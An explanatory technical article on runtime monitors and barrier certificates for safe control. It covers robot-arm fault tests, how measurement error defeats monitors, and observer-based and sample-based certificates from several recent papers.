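In tests with valid certificates, Cao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting states. With α = 0.05 and the adaptive strategy, no starting state had an alarm rate above 0.9%. With invalid certificates for two systems, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of the starting states. With a more cautious threshold, nearly half of the runs in one of these systems raised an alarm, although none became unsafe. An alarm is therefore evidence against the certificate, but doesn't necessarily mean that the system will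 become unsafe.

They also tested a robot arm controlled by a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, in 180 runs of up to 300 steps. An alarm stopped the arm. The false-alarm limits below follow from their theorem with α = 0.1:

| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
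|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46% |
| Higher early in the run | 10% | 36% |
| Constant | 10% | 22% |
| Lower early in the run | about 27% | 11% |

Lowering the threshold early in the run prevented the most exits but gave a much weaker limit on false alarms. The monitor raised no alarms in the test runs without a fault. In some runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Evaluating B and updating the score took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

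### If the monitor sees only the measured state

Both monitors need the true state, and Cao and colleagues leave partially observed systems to future work. If only a reading is available, the look-ahead monitor could start from all states within ε of it, but this assumes the very error bound that the monitor should be checking. With the constant error of −0.30 from the earlier example, the reading approaches 0.12. For ε = 0.25, the monitor would include positions only up to 0.37 and leave out the true one, near 0.42.

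The betting monitor can do even worse. Suppose B(x) = x², which never rises if the measurements are perfect, and the measurements have the constant error of −0.8 that makes the vehicle unsafe at the third step. The readings are −0.6, −0.14, 0.09 and 0.205, so the value of B computed from them falls from 0.36 to 0.04. The monitor raises no alarm because the vehicle seems to be moving towards the middle. Random noise can also cause extra false alarms, because the limit α applies only to values of B at true states.

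A monitor can still detect some excessive errors by comparing the readings with the plant's equations. Suppose the error is constantly −0.30 and the monitor tests whether all errors could have stayed within 0.25. The closest allowed explanation starts with an error of −0.25, which puts the vehicle 5 centimetres from its true position. Under the same steering commands, this gap grows by a fifth at each step. After 14 steps it is about 64 centimetres, and the explanation would require an error of 0.34, which exceeds the bound. The monitor can therefore reject the bound of 0.25 while the vehicle is still safe at about 0.42 metres.

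Running this test for every stored certificate would show which error bounds the readings have ruled out, so that a certificate for a larger bound can be used instead. But the test can never confirm that a bound holds. It also depends on an exact model, since an unmodelled push of 1 centimetre per step would explain the same readings with a constant error of −0.25. If the vehicle's distance stayed constant without steering, the gap wouldn't grow, so the test could never detect a constant error. Detecting one would then require a second sensor or a known landmark.

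### Doing without an error bound

No controller can keep the vehicle safe against every possible error of up to 5/6 of a metre, so a method without an error bound needs another assumption about the measurements. *Neural Network-based Co-design of Output-Feedback Control Barrier Function and Observer* (Jagabathula, Basu and Jagtap, 2025) assumes that the measurements are exact but incomplete. In one of its simulations, the controller of an electric motor has measurements of the motor's speed but not its current.

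An observer estimates the missing values by simulating the plant alongside the real one and correcting its estimate when the predicted measurement differs from the actual one. Such methods usually need a bound on the estimation error. Jagabathula and colleagues avoid needing one by making the certificate a function B(x, z) of both the true state x and the estimate z. B is at most 0 when x and z both start in the initial set, and positive when x is unsafe or z leaves its allowed region. If B can never go from zero or below to positive as the plant and observer evolve together, the true state stays safe even if the estimate is poor.

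The method assumes that the plant and the observer start in the same initial set, which is easy to arrange because engineers choose the observer's first estimate. The stronger assumptions are that the plant's equations are known and that the measurements contain no noise. With an unknown measurement error, the observer would make wrong corrections, and the step condition would have to cover every possible error, which would again require an error bound.

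Jagabathula and colleagues train the certificate, controller and observer together, and use Lipschitz constants to extend the conditions from samples to all states. For the motor, every pair of state and estimate is within 0.023 of a sample, and the Lipschitz constant is 2.312, so the conditions can worsen by up to 0.053176 between samples. The margin is 0.0532, which leaves a slack of 0.000024, although the paper reports 0.00024. They accept a training loss between 0.000001 and 0.0001 instead of zero, and a violation near the upper end of that range would break the proof for the motor. The pendulum and water-tank examples have about ten times as much slack. Training took about 2.5 hours with two state variables and 5.5 hours with three, because the samples have to cover both states and estimates.

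Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, replace the bound with independent samples. They know the plant's equations but not the distribution of the random disturbances that act on it, and they require the step condition to hold at every safe state for each sampled disturbance. Suppose the certificate has m adjustable coefficients that enter it linearly. With

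M ≥ (2/p) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

samples, they have confidence 1 − δ that the system stays in the certified set for k steps with probability at least (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.01, this gives 95% for five steps but only 13% for 200. Reaching 82% for 200 steps requires p = 0.001, which takes about 43,800 samples when δ = 0.001 and the polynomial has degree 4 in two variables (15 coefficients).

In return, the certified sets can be larger than those of worst-case certificates. On one test system, polynomials of degree 8 certified about 70% of the safe region with p = 0.2, compared with 45% for the worst case. On a predator-prey model, the worst-case method found no certified set, while sampling with p = 0.1 and degree 6 certified 73% of the safe region. On a jet-engine model, even sampling with p = 0.99 found none. Wu and colleagues then required the condition to hold only on average. This worked, but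 the guarantee covered just one step.

These results cover disturbances to the plant, not measurement errors. The theory should also apply to measurement errors if they are independent of each other and of the state, because the next state f(x, π(x + e)) then depends only on the current state and a random e. Engineers would need labelled data to sample the errors. They could use a neural certificate with only its last layer adjustable, since the certificate is linear in those weights, but the polynomial solvers used in the experiments couldn't handle such a certificate.

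Independence is a strong assumption for real sensors. Drift violates it, and a camera that misjudges the vehicle's position in one frame will probably misjudge it in the next. A conformal bound on whole runs allows for such dependence, but only if the calibration runs included it.
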